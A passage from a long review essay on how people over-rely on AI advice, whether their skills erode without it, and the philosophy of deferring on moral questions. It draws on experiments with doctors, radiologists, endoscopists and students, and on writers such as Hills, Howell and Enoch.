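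Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people give up "I don't know" answers to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, the loss would be small on most questions but serious on the few where the AI is guessing. Those few may also be the hardest to catch. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that clinicians defer more when an AI's output is harder to check independently. If better models make fewer mistakes, but mostly on questions that users cannot check, people may follow a larger share of those mistakes.

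The stakes were low in both experiments. Ten or twenty cents may not be enough to make someone think hard about the task, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that larger sums or a threat to one's reputation might close more of the gap. People who do online surveys for small payments also have a reason to hurry, but Shaw and Nave found that the gap between scores with an accurate and a faulty chatbot was about as large in their first study, which took place in a laboratory, as in their third, which took place online.

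Neither team tested people after taking the AI away. The results are therefore about over-reliance, and give no direct evidence of erosion.

### Doctors given faulty advice

Doctors diagnosing patients have more reason to be careful than people answering questions about films, and know more about their subject. Psychologists studying pilots were the first to describe automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated recommendation over available contrary evidence. Clinical researchers have since looked for it in medicine.

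*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual medical resources. The researchers gave half the doctors error-free recommendations and the other half a set with errors inserted in three of the six.

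Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors offered sound recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. Only half the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the average difference of 14 points implies a difference of about 28 points on each flawed case.

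The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether training helps, only that 20 hours of it did not fully protect them from bad advice. The patients were fictitious. In a clinic, any harm from a doctor's deference would fall on the patient, who may not know that AI was involved.

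An earlier study of radiologists found even larger effects. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers.

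Experience helped, but readers with years of practice were still wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The study began with a run of correct suggestions, which makes it more like ordinary use than the film questions were, because a good record gives people a reason to defer. Its error rate is less realistic, since a product that was wrong on 30% of cases would soon lose its good reputation if anyone checked.

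### What reduces over-reliance

Telling people that an AI can be wrong seems to do little. A general warning doesn't help readers decide which answers to doubt. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial with its result in the title, *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

Warnings about a particular answer have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Their reasoning scored 7.6 points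 higher than that of doctors who saw only the recommendations, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

This may overstate how well such a signal would work in practice. The researchers wrote the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to share them. Real mistakes often overlap between models, and a light based on three models would show green if all three made the same mistake.

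Designers most often try to prevent over-reliance by having the AI explain its advice, with mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving clinicians reasons for an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research concluding that explanations prevent blind acceptance only when they make it easier or more worthwhile to check the advice than to trust it. An explanation that shows which line of a blood test contradicts a diagnosis can meet this condition, but a fluent paragraph supporting the diagnosis usually won't, because the reader would have to redo the whole diagnosis to check it.

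Showing people the underlying evidence seems more promising. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people looked at eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict and its degree of certainty. They could open two evidence documents in the same window, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. They used it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. That 36% is well below the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first study, but these participants could easily avoid committing themselves by choosing more research, and the researchers had asked them to judge the AI.

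In this experiment, about 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. In earlier studies, where the AI gave links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. In one of those studies, by Kim and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources, although most never opened them. Warren and colleagues suspect that the names of credible sources had more effect than their contents. If so, an AI that cites respectable sources for a false claim could make people more likely to believe it.

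*Show me the evidence* randomly assigned participants to see reasons for the AI's verdict, reasons for its uncertainty, or no explanation. The three groups followed wrong verdicts at statistically similar rates (39%, 32% and 36%). But people given explanations read less. Only 55% and 57% of those two groups opened all the evidence documents, compared with 83% of the group without explanations. Some readers apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for the documents. Every participant could open the documents, so the experiment does not show how much access to them reduced over-reliance.

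A different approach makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as a form of cognitive forcing and credits it to Buçinca and colleagues, who concluded in 2021 that such measures can reduce over-reliance. Answering first gives people something to compare with the advice, so they at least notice a disagreement. A related design gives no recommendation and instead lists the evidence for and against each option.

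Answering first does not make people keep their answers, though. In Wolczynski and colleagues' personal finance experiment, everybody chose an option and rated their confidence before the AI replied. Participants who did not feel expert still switched to the AI's recommendation 73% of the time when it advised on every decision. Switching was not a mistake, because the advice was always sound, but some of them gave up an option that was just as good. Answering first also does little for people who have no idea of the answer, which was true of most people asked about Monica's car.

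In the same experiment, people who felt expert accepted 53% of the later advice from an AI that had stayed silent on some decisions, compared with 38% from an AI that always advised. This shows how silence affects people's willingness to listen, but not whether it protects them from errors, because neither AI gave bad advice.

If the AI in the film studies had withheld its guesses, it would have avoided most of its wrong answers. But withholding guesses might also create a new risk. Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the selective AI would advise when it judged its input to be beneficial, although it stayed silent at random. People who believe this have a reason to trust any advice they receive, so if a system is bad at recognising what it doesn't know, its remaining mistakes could become more persuasive.

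## Does judgement weaken once the AI is taken away?

The people who answered film questions and the users of Shaw and Nave's faulty chatbot still had their AI when the experiments ended. Worries about "deskilling" concern what happens afterwards. The word covers four things. Suppose a tax adviser gets software that classifies her clients' expenses.

- She accepts its classifications without thinking, but could still do the work herself if the software failed (unexercised judgement).
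- She used to classify expenses well, and after three years with the software she no longer can (lost skill).
- Her trainee, who has always had the software, never learns to do it (unformed skill).
- She could still work out a hard case, but without the software she gives up sooner, or no longer questions figures that look odd (weaker willingness).

Judgement erodes only when people lose skill or become less willing to judge for themselves, and only if the change lasts. People who still have their judgement but don't use it are over-relying on the software, and that ends when the software is taken away. The trainee hasn't lost any skill, because she never had it. But if every new adviser trains as she did, the profession will end up where it would have been if the older advisers had forgotten everything.

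Researchers have to test people without the AI to detect any of these except unexercised judgement. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 study, participants worked on logic puzzles alone, then with an optional AI, then alone again. When the researchers predicted final scores from scores in the middle phase, their predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and too low for people who had not.

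The test also needs a comparison group, because a doctor may perform worse this year than last for reasons other than AI, such as tiredness or a different mix of patients.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people immediately after taking away their AI assistant. They randomly assigned 1,222 adults in the United States to work with or without the assistant across three online experiments of about 13 to 15 minutes each. The assistant was GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

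In the first experiment, people solved fraction problems that increased from one step (5/6 − 1/3) to three. The AI group had help with the first 12. In the second, everyone took a short test alone, and then the AI group had help with 11 problems. The third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admission test, and the AI group had help with five of them.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
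|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But with the AI, even people who could not do fractions passed this check. The exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers excluded people based on a test taken before the AI appeared. The gap in solving shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear.

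In the reading experiment, which also screened people beforehand, the solve rate was 0.76 after AI help and 0.89 without it. Each person answered three questions, so the difference is about 0.4 of a question per person. The groups had 85 and 83 people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

Lost skill is an unlikely explanation for the lower solve rates, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems, and saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. Most of the AI group had missed that practice, so they more likely hadn't formed the skill, or at least hadn't refreshed it.

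The skip rates are better evidence about willingness, because a participant who skipped a problem gave up a free attempt at it. They contrast with the film questions, where people with AI were far less likely to decline to answer. Nobody can work out what car a film character drives by trying harder, so leaving that answer blank is often sensible, whereas most people who skipped a fraction problem could have made some progress on it.

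Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the skipping. People may get used to answers that arrive in seconds, so that ordinary effort feels slow, or they may never find out what they can do alone and so underestimate it. Annoyance is a third possibility, since the AI group had just lost something useful. The researchers tried to allow for this in the second and third experiments by giving the comparison group a sidebar that also disappeared, but that sidebar held only worked solutions they had already seen, or general tips on taking tests.

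How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by the comparison group, which never had the AI. The 12% who reported not using the AI at all solved 89%. Not using the AI can't have improved their skill with fractions, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the three easy problems at the start had not clearly separated the groups. Similar differences may explain some of the poor performance of people who asked for answers.

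The researchers tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasted until the next day.

### Learners with a chatbot, and with a tutor

For pupils still learning a subject, the main risk is that they fail to develop the skill. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial at a large Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions.

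*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that pupils who used a plain chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils who had only their textbooks, but 17% worse on the exam they then took without it. A tutoring version of the chatbot removed most of this harm. It raised practice scores by far more than the plain chatbot did, but the pupils who used it did not do clearly better on the exam than the textbook group.

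College students with ordinary ChatGPT have done better than that. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports an experiment in which 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay on it. AI was allowed in half the sessions and forbidden in the others. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and graders also gave higher ratings to the new essays they wrote without AI.

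The two experiments differ in what the AI replaced. The Turkish pupils could skip working through mathematics problems, which was what their exam required. The American students mostly asked ChatGPT for explanations. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and their test was about the topic. The time limit also mattered, because nobody could use the AI to finish early and leave.

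Contractor and Reyes also sorted the AI users by their chat logs. Students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but had no advantage in the essays they wrote a week later without it. This fits what Liu and colleagues saw among people who asked for answers. But only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten students, had the AI write for them, so this is weak confirmation.

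Results are similarly mixed for adults learning at work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a survey of this evidence, describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who had AI while learning an unfamiliar software library mastered less of it. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), people with less education did slightly better on follow-up questions after using an AI assistant than similar people who had never had it, and those with more education did no worse. The researchers call this "carry over" rather than learning, because the follow-up came immediately after the task and did not require new work. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

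An AI tutor carefully designed by an expert can improve learning as well as prevent harm. In an experiment by Kestin and colleagues (2025), first-year physics students at Harvard learned more, in less time, from a specialised AI tutor than from active-learning classes. Pupils who choose their own tools may use them quite differently.

### Thirty months of exam results

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. By June 2025, about 80% said they used generative AI. The researchers compared the change in each pupil's marks after they started using it with the change over the same months among pupils who never did.

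After six months of AI use, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 24% and 18% respectively, and these losses took about two years to develop fully. If the losses do build up that slowly, experiments lasting a day or a week miss most of them.

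These losses are extremely large. A 20% fall in the monthly exam average is 1.4 standard deviations, which would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the bottom 8% if marks follow a bell curve. Strömberg and colleagues point out that averaging over seven to nine subjects narrows the spread of marks, which makes the effect larger in standard deviations, and that it is about half as large when measured within single subjects. Even that would be a big effect for something pupils do at home.

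The method assumes that, without AI, the users' marks would have moved in step with the non-users'. But a boy who loses interest in school may download a chatbot to get through his homework, and his marks would have fallen anyway. Pupils also reported their own starting dates, though teachers had told them to check when they registered for each app.

Still, the pattern of exam losses supports the researchers' explanation. The losses were concentrated among the AI users, about 81% of them, who finished homework unusually quickly and with high marks, which suggests that the AI was doing it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. Again, though, pupils chose how to use the AI, so those who kept working may simply have been more motivated.

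Pupils' exam scores could fall short in this way either because they forget what they knew or because they never learn what their classmates are learning. The losses in the entrance exams grew slowly, which fits the second explanation better, because those exams cover years of work and a pupil who missed one topic will struggle with the next.

### Experienced doctors on days without AI

Loss of a skill is best studied in people who already have it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A doctor's skill is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

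*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). In the three months after, on days without AI, they found them in 22.4% (145 of 648). If nothing else had changed, about one more patient in every 17 would have gone home with an adenoma that the doctor would earlier have found.

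But the centres also became busier. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of the study's colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The later patients were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more often male, which makes them more likely. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

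The results on days with AI give another reason for doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients examined with AI, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Yet Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials which found that this kind of AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. The figures fit two explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the explanation that doctors' unaided skill had fallen, and that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skill had already slipped.

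Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, is also mainly concerned that the patients seen before and after the AI was introduced may not have been comparable. In a later reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors described it as "hypothesis-generating". In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that the doctors had reallocated their skill. A doctor whose AI reliably spots growths might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on uncovering hidden parts of the bowel. That would be harmless while the AI is on, but perhaps not when it is off, so they recommend regular practice without it.

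### What other colonoscopy studies found

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Norwegian researchers Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
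|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After they lost it, their rate stayed above its starting level, but the difference almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Between the first and last phases, six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same, which looks like ordinary variation.

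The trial could have missed a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, or with a small rise. Everybody went through the phases in the same order, so the less experienced doctors gained ordinary experience as the study went on, which could have hidden some harm. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile their result with the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Doctors may look less carefully while they are used to the AI's help and recover after they stop using it. In that case, their unaided work would suffer on days without AI, but they would not have lost their skill.

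A Japanese study makes this less convincing. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. Like the Polish doctors, the doctors there worked both with and without AI. Their detection rate without it did not decline, and those who had started with high rates kept improving. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system and that the study left out beginners.

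There is a little evidence about beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared the later independent work of six Polish endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI. Those who had trained with it did better. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result goes against the worry that beginners who train with AI fail to develop the skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified the Polish study of experienced endoscopists as the only direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians. Later results from Norway and Japan point the other way, so it seems more likely than not that the fall in that study overstates what AI does to experienced endoscopists.

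People in other jobs may lose skill when they rely on automation. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues cite research on airline pilots whose manual flying had worsened through heavy use of automation. A pilot may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight, whereas an endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout. Perhaps that is why the pilots' skill faded and the endoscopists' mostly didn't, but nobody has compared the two directly.

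### Brain recordings and surveys

Some of the most widely reported evidence is much weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues at MIT recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Zhou reports that the ChatGPT group had the lowest neural engagement. Strömberg and colleagues report that people in this group also had trouble recalling their own arguments.

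Brain recordings of people using ChatGPT are evidence that they aren't exercising their judgement, not that they have lost it. Only the study's final session bears on whether judgement weakens, because people who had used ChatGPT then wrote without it, while people who had written unaided used it. Only 18 people took part, split between the two groups. The unaided writers had also had several sessions of practice that the ChatGPT users had not, so even a clear difference between the groups would not show that anybody had lost a skill.

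Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work, asking them to describe occasions when they had used it and how much critical thinking they had done. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically. The news site Futurism covered the survey in *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025). But the researchers didn't test anybody's skills, with or without AI. They asked respondents how hard they had thought while using it. The article quotes the researchers' warning that automation can leave people's judgement "atrophied and unprepared", but a survey of this kind cannot confirm that this happens.

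People's reports of their own AI use are also unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 37 people said they had not used the assistant, but the chat records show that about six of them had sent it messages. People would find it even harder to notice a slow decline in their own judgement, because they would be using that judgement to look for it.

Even an objective test of reasoning would not settle the matter if researchers merely compared people who use AI a lot with people who don't. Suppose that AI has no effect at all on reasoning. Of 200 students, 100 are keen and score 80 on a reasoning test, and 100 are not and score 60. Suppose also that 20 of the keen students and 80 of the others rely heavily on AI. The heavy users then average

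*(20 × 80 + 80 × 60) / 100 = 64*

and the light users average

*(80 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 100 = 76*

The heavy users score 12 points lower even though AI has harmed none of them. A correlation could also hide a real loss of judgement if the ablest students took up AI first. The same caution applies to a survey of 299 students at Oregon State University. Only before-and-after measurements or random assignment can separate AI's effect on people from differences in who chooses to use it.

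### Go players and calculators

In at least one field, the board game Go, people's judgement has improved since machines overtook them. The program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues used a Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals' moves improved after superhuman programs appeared, and they played more moves that nobody had tried before.

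Go professionals are unusual because they can study with an AI but have to play without it, so every tournament game tests their unaided skill, and their income depends on the result. The programs also show them how good each move was, feedback that most experiments on AI advice leave out. Some of the improvement may be memorised openings rather than better judgement. Even so, the improvement shows that contact with a superior machine need not weaken human skill. But a lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft all her arguments isn't studying with it as the Go players do.

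People who think the worry is overblown usually compare AI to the pocket calculator, and for arithmetic the evidence is fairly reassuring. Hembree and Dessart (1986), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education*, pooled 79 studies. In almost every school year, pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became slightly better at pencil-and-paper mathematics. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found no harm to pupils' skills, even when they were tested without calculators.

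But these pupils still had lessons in arithmetic, and their teachers decided when the calculators came out. A calculator user must also choose which sum to enter and notice when the answer makes no sense, whereas a chatbot can do those parts too. The Chinese pupils who finished their homework so quickly had apparently handed over the whole exercise, which they could not have done with a calculator in history or politics. In the Turkish school, the plain chatbot more closely resembles a calculator used without a teacher, and the tutoring version a calculator used with one.

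### How long the follow-ups last

A study can be long because people used AI for a long time, or because researchers kept testing them long after they stopped. A study needs both to show erosion, because erosion is a lasting loss.

| Study | When people worked without AI | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use | Missed practice, weaker willingness |
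| Bastani and colleagues | In the same session | Unformed skill |
| Contractor and Reyes | Immediately, and a week later | Unformed skill |
| Strömberg and colleagues | In exams up to two years or more after starting, with AI still in use at home | Unformed skill |
| Budzyń and colleagues | On days without AI, within about three months of its arrival | Lost skill |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, over three years | Lost skill |
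| Pedersen and colleagues | For months after the AI was gone | Lost skill |

Among these studies, the Norwegian trial ran the longest, about three and a half years, and the longest follow-up in a randomised trial is one week. In a trial that Liu and colleagues cite, Barcaui (2025) gave undergraduates a surprise test about six weeks after they had studied a topic, and those who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less of it. These students had either forgotten new material or never properly learned it, so the result doesn't show what happens to a skill that somebody has had for years.

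Pedersen and colleagues came closest to testing for erosion, because the experienced doctors they studied had a measured skill, used AI, and then went on working without it. On average, those doctors' final colonoscopies came about four months after the ones they did with AI. In these studies, nobody who did worse without AI then got a period of practice to see whether the skill came back.

Nor has anyone run such a test on judgement in the full sense. Fraction problems, exam questions and polyp detection all have right answers that somebody can check. Finding a polyp takes a trained eye, which is closer to judgement than arithmetic is, but the evidence of loss is weakest there. The clearest losses are in schoolwork, among pupils who let the AI do the exercises.

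## Deferring on moral questions

Many philosophers think that taking a moral verdict on trust is a poor way to reach one, even when the verdict is correct and no one loses skill as a result.

Suppose a man wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat. As Hills points out in *Moral Testimony* (2013), nobody minds if he takes a friend's word that animals can suffer. But it seems odd if he also takes her word that eating them is wrong, and gives up meat without further thought. It would not seem odd for him to trust weather forecasts all his life.

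Ten years before ChatGPT appeared, Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagined a phone app, Google Morals, that answers ethical questions as reliably as a map app gives directions. He thought there seems to be something wrong with a person who simply defers to the app, even if moral truths are objective and it always finds them. He accepted that young children have to defer and that a sociopath often ought to, but he claimed that moral deference has a drawback that asking for directions lacks, and that this drawback remains even when deferring is the best thing to do.

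### Is the problem only that moral experts are hard to find?

Deferring to a moral adviser might seem stranger than deferring to a weather forecaster only because forecasters build up a record that anyone can check. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, raises this strangeness as a problem for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If there are such facts, some people should be better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to geographers. She thinks part of the explanation is that we cannot check anybody's moral accuracy without relying on our own moral reasoning. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, suggest that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to someone no better placed than oneself.

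However, reliability can't fully explain why deferring on moral questions seems wrong. Howell considers a person with brain damage who has forgotten her moral views and learns that she used to think abortion wrong. If she had forgotten her husband's name, she could sensibly accept what she used to believe about it. Readopting her belief about abortion in this way seems wrong, although she has no reason to think she was a worse judge then than she is now. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, adds that people have no independent check on their own moral accuracy either. If the missing check were the problem, it would count just as much against thinking the question through oneself.

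### What the deferring person lacks

A more promising explanation concerns the person who defers, whatever the quality of the advice. It runs as follows:

1. Acting well means doing the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. Nobody can act for those reasons without grasping why the act is right.
3. Deference supplies the verdict without this grasp.
4. So someone who acts on a deferred verdict does not act fully well, even if the verdict is correct.

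Hills calls this grasp moral understanding and treats it as a set of abilities. A woman who understands why it is wrong to read her sister's diary can follow an explanation of why, and give one in her own words. She can work out the verdict from the reason, and the reason from the verdict. She can also do this in similar cases, such as whether to look through a colleague's phone. Someone who only knows that reading the diary is wrong might have to ask again about the phone. Moral understanding takes practice, as riding a bicycle does, and people usually can't acquire it just by being told things.

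The argument draws on Kant's distinction between acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. Kant compares two shopkeepers who both give the right change, one because it is his duty and the other out of self-interest. Both conform to duty, but only the first man's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. In her view, his action has no moral worth even if he means well, because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* makes the same link to Kant, arguing that a person who does something simply because someone told them to is not acting from duty.

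Kant's example alone doesn't show that the action of the man who took advice lacks moral worth. Kant's two shopkeepers differ in their motives, and the man who took advice has the better motive, since he wants to do what is right. Hills needs the further premise that acting from duty requires understanding as well as good will.

Howell rejects that premise. He imagines Sally and Bobby, who both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, whereas Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally isn't thinking of the priest, so she seems to be acting for the right reason even though she learned it by deferring. A defender of the argument could reply that "lying is wrong" is only a verdict. A lie is wrong because of what it does to the person who believes it, and Sally may not know what that is.

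Enoch (2014), in *Moral Deference*, defends deference but gives a similar explanation of why it seems "fishy". He traces the unease to the emotions that go with moral judgements, which are about the particular thing that is good or bad rather than goodness or badness in general. We would want a father who humiliated his son to be sorry for the humiliation. If he were sorry only for doing something a trusted adviser counts as wrong, his regret would be about the wrong thing, however sincere it was.

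Sometimes an adviser gives reasons along with the verdict. Sliwa points out that a friend can tell me that what I am about to do is wrong because it is cruel, so I can defer to her and still know why it is wrong. According to Covaci (2019), if I see how the reason supports the verdict and believe the verdict on that basis, my friend has persuaded me and I am no longer deferring. If I can repeat the reason but don't see how it supports the verdict, I am still taking her word for it. This distinction matters for chatbots because they nearly always give reasons.

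Howell also doubts that understanding is what matters most. His character Ursula reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it, but she is bad at explaining her actions and leaves that to cleverer people. She seems admirable. Another character, Urkel, has studied ethics but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google Morals whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, and then reasons fluently from the answer. He seems worse off than Ursula, although he has most of the abilities that Hills lists.

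Howell concludes that a moral belief taken on trust bypasses the person's character. If a man looks up every moral question and acts on the answer, his truthful acts show that he wants to do right, but not that he is honest. Hills replies that a belief taken on trust can fit well with a person's other beliefs and motivate her to act, while a gut feeling may do neither. Both think the person who defers lacks something, though they disagree about what it is.

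### Could the odd cases have other explanations?

Sliwa thinks there is nothing especially wrong with moral deference, and that philosophers have chosen misleading examples. One is about Sam, who sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save her. Sam's call is disturbing because he needed to ask, but given his confusion, he should do as his friend says. In another example, someone takes a friend's word that eating meat is wrong. The trouble there is that thoughtful people disagree about meat, and another friend might have said the opposite. It would be just as unwise to take one expert's word on whether a disputed painting is a Monet. In other cases, people ask for advice only so that they can blame the adviser if things go wrong.

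These explanations cover many cases, but perhaps not one in Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*. Someone believes, purely on a friend's word, that it would be wrong to hunt arctic foxes to extinction. Few people would dispute this, and she has no hidden motive for asking. But if the friend's word is still her only reason twenty years later, that seems disappointing. Nobody would be disappointed if she still relied on the friend for what she knows about the foxes' mating habits. Knutzen infers that how people first acquire a moral belief matters much less than how they go on holding it. On this view, people do no harm by accepting a verdict when a decision is urgent if they think about it later, but they need a justification for never doing so.

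### When someone else pays for the mistake

Sliwa describes a girl called Susan whose friends have been playing pranks on a new classmate. The friends insist they are only teasing. Susan worries that it has become bullying, but she doesn't want to get them into trouble and can't decide, so she asks a wise friend whose judgement she trusts. Suppose this friend tells her that it is bullying and that she should step in, and Susan believes her and does so.

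Susan has good reason to defer. She may be biased in favour of her friends, and she can't correct for that bias without knowing its size. Thinking longer might only help her talk herself out of an answer she doesn't like. Enoch argues that, other things being equal, we must minimise our risk of doing wrong. Deferring to a better judge is therefore sometimes a duty. Knutzen agrees that refusing to defer in such a case can be reckless. If Susan insisted on deciding for herself and got it wrong, the new girl would suffer.

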